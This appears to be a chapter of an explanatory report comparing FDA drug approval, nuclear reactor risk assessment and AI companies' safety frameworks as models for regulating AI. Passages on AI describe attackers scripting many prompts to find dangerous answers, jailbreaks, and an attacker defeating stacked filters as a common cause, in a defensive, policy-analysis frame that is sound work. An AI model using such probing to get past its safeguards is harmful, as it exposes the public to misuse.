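Testing starts in the laboratory and on animals. The company then files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details, plans for the human trials and data from any earlier use in people. The FDA has 30 days to review the application. It can stop the trial if, for example, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the investigators are unqualified. Thalidomide reached patients because this check did not yet exist.

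FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for the phases that follow:

| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | What dose can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Does it look promising in patients, and what harm does it do? | 33% |
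| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Does it benefit a specific group of patients, and are there less common side effects? | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | What happens in wider or longer use? | – |

If 100 drugs enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass phase 3. Most failures come before phase 3, which has the largest and most expensive trials.

The company next submits everything it has learned, including animal data and reports of all its studies. The FDA's team normally has 6 to 10 months to review the submission. Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists each examine their part of the evidence, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data. FDA's *Step 4* explains that the team then makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The agency may first consult an outside committee of experts,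 which includes a patient representative.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its known risks for a stated use, rather than applying a single limit on acceptable risk. It can therefore approve a cancer treatment with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill. The official who approves the drug accepts the remaining risk on behalf of the public.

Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, meaning compulsory testing and a regulator's veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly than they otherwise would. They also have a reason to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on drugs the same agency has yet to review. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

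After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects, and it can change a drug's warnings, order further studies or take the drug off the market. The weak point is follow-through on further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do them.

### What a clean trial cannot rule out

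Monitoring matters because even a phase 3 trial is too small to find rare harms. The arithmetic is the same as for the pharmacy's chatbot. If none of $n$ patients has a particular serious reaction, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and noted that it works for any $n$ above 30.

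A drug with millions of users can therefore pass a clean trial and still injure thousands of people:

| Patients, none with the reaction | Upper limit on the rate | Possible cases among 10 million users |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The real limit is often looser than this because many trial participants receive a placebo or an older drug and so don't count towards $n$. A reaction that takes two years to develop also won't appear in a shorter trial.

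For an AI model, the rule covers accidental failures but not deliberate misuse. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 prompts of some kind. It would probably pass 3,000 random tests, and an ordinary user who asks one question is very unlikely to see the failure. But someone who runs a script with 30,000 varied prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and usually needs fewer attempts. The attacker can then publish the successful prompt for others to use. With a drug, one patient's bad reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely.

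For misuse, it is more informative to measure how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to find a failure. Passing a set of random tests provides little evidence of how hard that is.

### Vioxx, a harm found after approval

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. If a reaction occurs only with the drug and none of 5,000 people has it, the rule of three puts its true rate below about 1 in 1,700, with 95% confidence. Heart attacks are harder to assess because some patients would have them anyway, so a trial has to show that they are more common in the drug group than in the comparison group.

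The first warning sign came in 2000 from a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether Merck was right, and the drug stayed on sale, with a new warning added in 2002.

The evidence that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx came from a trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Merck gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, and the difference became clear only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval. David Graham, a safety official at the FDA, and colleagues later estimated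 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Earlier trials could miss this because detecting it takes many participants. By a standard calculation, a trial needs roughly 3,400 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.78 to 1.50 events, and more if the risk takes time to appear. Bigger trials before approval would have helped, and so would a regulator able to demand the right trial at the first sign of harm. In 2007, three years after the withdrawal, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to require such studies and changes to a drug's warnings.

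### The Covid-19 vaccines, an accelerated approval

Phased testing can take less than seven years. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in one continuous trial, which began with small groups in the spring and expanded to its main stage on 27 July. Moderna started a phase 3 trial of about 30,000 people on the same day, before its phase 2 trial had finished.

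Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial enrolled more than 43,000 people. Of the 170 who developed Covid-19 at least a week after the second dose, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, which implies an efficacy of about 95%. The FDA authorised emergency use on 11 December, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

The companies saved time mostly by working on several steps at once. Governments ordered doses in advance, so manufacturers could prepare production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Scientists had already spent years on the underlying methods, and the virus was spreading so widely that the trials soon had enough cases to compare. The trials themselves were much larger than usual.

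Following people over time was harder to speed up. The FDA asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose before it would consider an emergency authorisation, a lower standard than full approval. Even these trials missed a rare side effect, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart), which monitoring linked to the vaccines in 2021. It affected roughly 1 in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose. About 21,700 people had received the vaccine in the main trial, so by the rule of three the trial could rule out only rates above about 1 in 7,200, even if everyone had faced the same risk. For teenage boys alone, it could rule out only much higher rates. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, about six months after the first authorisation.

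### Does the FDA take too long?

Delaying a drug that works leads to deaths it could have prevented. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they had gained. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was about 56,000 years of life.

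A fall in the number of drugs is not entirely a loss, though, because many earlier drugs did not work. The 1962 law ordered a review of drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Speed can also reduce safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, although FDA staff disputed the data.

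These findings are reasonably consistent. Adding reviewers is a good way to save time, while a fixed deadline may just shift the risk to patients.

The argument resumed in February 2026, when the FDA stopped requiring two pivotal trials (large trials meant to support approval) by default. One pivotal trial plus confirming evidence, such as a well-understood biological mechanism, is now normally enough. Senior FDA officials Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years.

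A second trial reduces the chance of approving a useless drug. An inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But a second trial can also reject a drug that works. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 drugs reach this stage, 300 of them work, and a working drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial. On average, 270 working drugs and about 18 useless ones would pass one trial. Requiring success in two would eliminate nearly all the useless ones, but also reject 27 more of the working drugs.

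The case for one trial is therefore better than it first looks for showing that a drug works, but weaker for detecting rare side effects. Halving the number of patients from 3,000 to 1,500 doubles the rate of a side effect that a trial could miss entirely, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a similar concern about drugs for diabetes and high cholesterol, which so many people take that even one large trial may not show all the risks.

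Prasad and Makary promised better data collection after approval. That would answer much of the concern, but only if companies finish their studies and the FDA has the staff to check them. According to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026), the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before.

### An FDA for AI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI deployed on a large scale. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The White House had rejected the idea three months earlier. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruling out formal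 licensing.

Others prefer different models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits because he doesn't want the White House to control the regulator.

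Some of the FDA's methods would transfer well to AI. The FDA places the burden of proof on the drugmaker, and Anderljung and Korinek would likewise place it on the AI developer. Gates between stages also make sense, because they limit the number of people exposed while little is known about the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they released Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in stages. The thalidomide case suggests that the first gate should come before wide testing, since a "trial" with 20,000 patients and little supervision was in effect a release.

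A third useful feature, which gets less attention, is that the FDA knows about a trial before it starts, so a company cannot easily run ten trials and report only the best one. An AI developer can repeat a safety test privately and choose which results to publish. Requiring developers to register important tests in advance and report all the results would be much easier than building a full approval system.

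Drug approval also depends on conditions that frontier AI does not meet, such as a fixed product. A Vioxx tablet in 2004 had the same active ingredient as one in 1999, so evidence from one trial applied to every user. AI models keep changing after release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators therefore have trouble deciding what counts as a new product and whether they can combine evidence from different versions.

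Drugs also have a defined use. The label states who should take the drug and for what, so the FDA can compare benefit and risk for that use. Doctors do prescribe drugs for other purposes, but they are trained professionals whom patients can sue. A general-purpose AI model, however, may both write school essays and search for software flaws, and a single comparison of benefit and risk can't cover both uses.

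The hardest condition to meet is a measurable endpoint. Drug trials count heart attacks, deaths or cases of infection. Nobody can run a trial that counts engineered pandemics, so AI testers measure abilities that might lead to one. Medicine also uses indirect measures, called surrogate endpoints, in place of the outcomes people care about. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and national data later confirmed that deaths had fallen. AI researchers have no comparable record linking scores on tests of biological knowledge to actual attacks, and compiling one for the worst harms would require those harms to occur.

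Testers can also miss a danger because they have not thought of it. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Enforcement would be difficult but probably possible. Drug regulators get help from doctors, insurers and hospitals, which makes an illegal medicine hard to sell widely. AI has few such institutions, but a large training run needs a data centre, whose operator could report it. Carpenter and Ezell also describe how European drug regulators, once more lenient than the FDA, gradually moved towards its stricter standards, so competition between countries does not always weaken rules.

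A regulator would do better to approve a particular version of a model, with specified safeguards and a specified group of users, and require a new decision when any of these changed substantially. Copying the whole drug approval system would make little sense because developers replace their models within months. The regulator could start with the few dangers for which useful tests exist, but it would need many more specialists than most governments now have. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who receive hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter.

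They suggest that governments could work up to requiring approval gradually, learning from reporting rules and better tests, much as drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to veto new drugs. But much of the knowledge behind drug regulation came from disasters, and they concede that the most severe AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape.

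## Nuclear reactors: deciding how much risk to accept

Nuclear regulators could not rely on trials as the FDA does, because nobody can run a trial that counts reactor meltdowns. Instead, they learned to calculate the chance of accidents that had never happened. In the United States and Britain, they also published how large a chance they would accept.

### From fixed rules to calculated risk

At first, regulators relied on distance. In the late 1940s an American advisory committee led by the physicist Edward Teller wanted an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles of

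$$r=0.01\sqrt{P}$$

where $P$ is the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, where the government made plutonium for weapons, needed five miles. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the zones soon extended beyond the borders of even that remote site.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, also used fixed design rules. Designers had to show that a plant could cope with each accident on a list of "design-basis accidents", such as a burst coolant pipe. Engineers judged which accidents were credible enough for the list.

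Attempts to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident failed for two decades. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried in 1953, but its statisticians didn't know reactors and its engineers didn't know statistics. A government study in 1957 described alarming consequences from a worst-case accident. Some of the experts its staff consulted refused on principle to estimate how likely one was. During an update of the study in the mid-1960s, a contractor put the chance of catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run on average for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC did not publish the update, and when Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the agency refused and promised a new study.

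Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Congress abolished the AEC because of its conflicting duties before he finished, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. It was the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, a calculation of what could go wrong, how likely it was and how much harm it would do.

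Rasmussen's team estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt for each year a reactor runs, and expected most melts to kill nobody. For 100 reactors together, they estimated a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident killing 1,000 people or more. They pointed out that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many. They left it to wider society to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

### Event trees and fault trees

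The team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the smaller faults that could cause it.

In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity once every ten years on average. Its emergency cooling fails if a pump breaks, a valve sticks or someone has left the system switched off after maintenance. The chances of these are 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.3%, so the fault tree puts the total chance of failure at about 1%. Engineers have records of pumps, valves and human mistakes, so they can estimate how often the whole system would fail even if it never has.

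The plant has a second cooling system that also fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing power and both systems is

$$0.1\times0.01\times0.01=0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. But one technician might service both pumps wrongly, or one flood might drown them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, the calculation becomes

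$$0.1\times(0.001+0.009^2)\approx0.000108$$

or about 1 in 10,000. The event tree has three outcomes:

| Outcome after losing power | Yearly chance, independent failures | Yearly chance, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| First system works | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| First fails, second works | 0.00099 | 0.00089 |
| Both fail | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

In a fleet of 100 such plants, one would lose all cooling about once in 1,000 years if the failures were independent, but about once in 93 years with the shared causes. Adding a third identical system would reduce each plant's yearly chance of losing all cooling only from 0.000108 to 0.000100 if the same causes disabled all three. Halving the share of common-cause failures would reduce it to 0.000059. Making the backups different from each other is therefore often better than installing more of them.

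### The critics and Three Mile Island

After complaints in Congress that WASH-1400 sounded far too certain, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether WASH-1400's core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that its probabilities were more uncertain than the factor of five either way that Rasmussen's team had given. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had handled common-cause failures poorly. The reviewers also pointed out that nobody can prove that a tree includes every route to an accident.

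Reactors had not run for long enough to test Rasmussen's estimate. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that excluded only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, and his estimate was 300 times lower. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a figure so far below what experience had shown. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., was more favourable to the industry. It concluded that the estimate was probably 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were 13 times too small.

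In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and told Congress that it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. The policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979) still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to compare designs and rank problems, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

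Ten weeks later, cooling pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps failed too, and a relief valve stuck open while the control panel indicated that it was closed. Coolant drained, and operators shut down pumps they needed. Part of the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

Rasmussen's team had studied a different design and had not predicted this sequence. But they had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that worried most regulators. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the accident restored the study's credibility. The study's ranking of dangers had been valuable even though its headline number was unreliable.

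### The American safety goals

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the NRC set safety goals (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The NRC adopted them in 1986, after a trial period. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. These limits are roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year, respectively. Many in the industry had argued for a limit of 1% instead.

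Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and medicine, so NRC staff often use a simpler target for the reactor itself: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The invented plant would meet this target comfortably if its failures were independent, but would miss it slightly once the shared causes of failure were included, even without counting other kinds of accident.

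Travers notes that the goals were "not a regulation". They mainly influenced how the NRC decides whether an improvement to an existing plant is worth requiring. In 1995 the NRC called for more use of probabilistic assessment in all its work, to complement the fixed design rules. It still uses both.

This process was slow. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, 29 years before the NRC set its safety goals. WASH-1400 identified a total loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. These delays mattered less than they would for AI, because reactors run for decades and an analysis of one remains useful for years.

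### The British limits

After a public inquiry into plans for a reactor at Sizewell, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The Executive responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry.

The Executive distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust someone to keep reducing it. The framework sorts risks into three regions. No ordinary benefit can justify an **unacceptable** risk. The operator may run a **tolerable** risk only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A **broadly acceptable** risk is so small that the regulator need not ask for further improvements.

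| Yearly risk of death | The Executive's use of the figure |
|---:|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that any large group of workers should bear |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

The Executive based these figures on risks people already ran. Large groups of British workers normally accepted a risk of at most about 1 in 1,000. The Executive set the public's limit at a tenth of that, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the second inquiry, proposed the stricter figure that became the benchmark for new stations.

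ALARP requires an operator to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new filter would cut each of 1,000 neighbours' yearly risk of death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000 for 20 years. It would prevent 0.6 deaths on average. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £1.2 million. A £3 million filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the regulator would probably insist on it because the original risk is close to the limit. If the risk were already below 1 in a million, the regulator would not ask for the filter.

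The operator is responsible for safety and must satisfy government inspectors with a safety case. In the system the Executive described, the operator needed a licence before starting construction and the inspectors' consent for important later steps, including restarting a reactor after each periodic shutdown. Inspectors aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time on site. To run a plant beyond an agreed period, the operator had to compare it with modern standards and make all reasonably practicable improvements. The regulator published its conclusions.

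The Health and Safety Executive left Parliament and the public to decide whether nuclear power was worth its risks. It later extended its framework for judging which nuclear risks were tolerable to workplace hazards generally. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now regulates nuclear safety, and its numerical targets for accidents guide inspectors but are not legal limits.

### How well the numbers hold up

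The Fukushima accident of 2011 was a large-scale common-cause failure. The plant's emergency power worked as intended after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled it along with other vital systems, and three reactors melted down. An analyst who treats backup generators as independent, or neighbouring reactors as separate risks, will badly underestimate the chance of such an accident.

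In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several systems that were supposed to be independent. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Regulators have since added fires, earthquakes and floods to their risk calculations. For natural events too rare to estimate, the British approach is to build in extra strength. The EU now wants AI developers to include a similar safety margin.

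Operating experience now allows a crude check on WASH-1400. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and severe accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have melted five cores. That is one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was therefore too low by a factor of three to five, although the count includes designs his team never studied. This is a respectable result for a forecast made with so little data, but the error is at the edge of the team's stated uncertainty.

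Some of the study's figures were much less meaningful. At Browns Ferry, the last four relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and an appendix to WASH-1400 put the chance of their failing sooner at 63%. Lewis and colleagues objected that the calculation ignored how the valves had failed and took the one observed time as the average of an exponential distribution. That assumption always gives $1-e^{-1}$, or 63%, whatever the observed time.

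Owners' risk calculations can also depend heavily on the analyst. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, reported that the calculated risk at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was 13 times that of its sister plant, until a recalculation reduced the ratio to two. The group complained that the NRC required owners to do these calculations without setting minimum standards for them. The NRC issued guidance on the calculations' technical quality in 2004.

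An accurate estimate of a risk doesn't show that the people exposed to it have agreed to it. A rock climber takes a much larger risk than a nuclear power station's neighbours face, but chooses it and gets the enjoyment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that regulated risks move burdens from some people to others, and sometimes to later generations, so it wanted public discussion and representative institutions to decide whether to accept them. This provides only partial consent, since some French reactors could contaminate southern Britain, whose residents have no vote in France.

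Limits on individual risk also allow very large disasters. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone in Britain would just meet the benchmark for each person. The Executive therefore considered "societal risk" separately and suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major disaster each year was about the most society would tolerate. It thought people could reasonably demand much better from a technology they were free to reject.

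### Calculating the risks of AI

Several groups are trying to adapt these methods to AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts and focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways of losing control of AI. They note that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

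In scenario-based estimation, analysts break an attack into steps and estimate the probability of each. In a Bayesian network, they draw a diagram of linked variables, where the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. A new test result changes the estimates throughout the network.

In a simple scenario model with invented figures, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on hospitals, 1% succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a yearly loss of $50 million. Experts think a new AI model would raise the number of attempts to between 1,200 and 2,000, and the success rate to between 1.2% and 3%. The yearly loss would then be between $72 million and $300 million, so the AI model would add between $22 million and $250 million. The range is wide, but the developer can still compare it with the cost of better safeguards.

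The main weakness is the lack of failure rates for AI. Nuclear analysts get theirs from operating history, component tests and expert judgment, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. AI analysts have little history, so they have to rely much more on judgment. They can measure indirect evidence of risk, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test. But as with tests of biological knowledge, nobody has a good record linking scores to real attacks.

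AI systems also face deliberate attacks. Suppose a developer puts three filters on a model and each misses 1% of dangerous requests. If the misses were independent, only one dangerous request in a million would get through. But an attacker will look for a request that defeats all three, which makes the attacker a common cause of failure. Using different AI systems as filters should help, though perhaps not much. The Executive's document describes experiments in which programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes, and models trained on similar data may do so too.

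Jackson and colleagues point out that experts disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold as well as how likely it is. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, their ordinary average is 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0.3%. Neither average resolves the disagreement, and a regulator with a limit of 1% would block the model if it used the ordinary average but allow it if it used the geometric mean.

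*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a method that avoids some of this false precision. Assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and what it could affect. They then give risk levels in bands and record their assumptions.

The probability of disaster is still worth stating, because a decision to release a model implies a limit on it anyway. A company that expects $10 billion in benefits from a model that might cause a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the chance of disaster is below 1%. If the company says so, others can ask for its reasons, but they can't tell whether they disagree if it says only that the risk is "low".

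The NRC's 1979 instructions would be a sensible starting point for AI. They were to use risk estimates to compare options, to show how uncertain the estimates are, and not to base a decision on them alone. Lewis and colleagues add that analysts who can only establish bounds should give bounds, and should not be pressed to quantify what they cannot. They also found WASH-1400 so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. AI developers should therefore publish as much of their risk calculations as security allows.

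Cyberattacks are the best place to begin, because they are frequent enough to test the forecasts within a year or two. For engineered pandemics or loss of control, forecasters would be more honest to give wide ranges, and regulators would have to rely more on fixed safeguards. Someone would also have to choose the acceptable level of risk. The British figures went through public comment and a public inquiry, but an AI developer that sets its own limit makes that choice for other people without consulting them.

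## Company safety frameworks: thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI developers began publishing their own limits in 2023. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). More companies joined them after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks.

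Most of these frameworks rest on an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (the capability threshold), the developer must have specified safeguards in place before the next step, which may be release, internal use or further training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as a shared feature a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

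People with different forecasts can agree on a rule that triggers safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists next year and someone who thinks it never will can both accept the rule, because it requires little of the company until then. For the same reason, a commitment that no model has yet triggered is weak evidence of what the company will do when one does.

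### From threat scenario to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a threshold for biological and chemical weapons based on a scenario in which terrorists with only basic technical training use a model to make a known weapon. OpenAI tracks only risks of severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

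A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Fixing the year matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever else was on the market, an ability would stop counting as dangerous once a rival had released it.

Automated tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. Testers give the best available tools to a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. It treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users often find ways to get more out of it later.

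Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study with human participants.

If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff list the ways someone could use it to cause the harm and choose a safeguard against each. They also decide how to measure how well each safeguard works and set a minimum result. They can train the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks, monitor use to catch an attacker in time, or give access only to people they trust. OpenAI must also protect the model's weights from theft. A Safeguards Report then sets out the evidence and the remaining risk.

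OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts the residual risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The chief executive therefore approves a model much as an FDA official approves a drug, but is also responsible for the company's revenue.

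Each of OpenAI's three tracked categories has a second, higher threshold:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole engineering process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
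| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The framework did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified them.

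### Anthropic's policy, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, and required that models be tested at fixed intervals.

A year later the company reviewed how well it had followed these rules and found four lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The revised policy of October 2024 allowed six months between rounds instead of three, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also replaced specified tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold.

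The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* retained the central promise that the company would deploy a model only if its abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for the ability to do AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one. This was sensible given the unclear result, because wrongly assuming the model was safe would have been much worse than preparing an unnecessary report.

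Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

The industry-wide recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ clearly for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The recommendation calls for a strong argument that the model would not make even well-funded groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require protecting it against theft by leading state hackers. Anthropic plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

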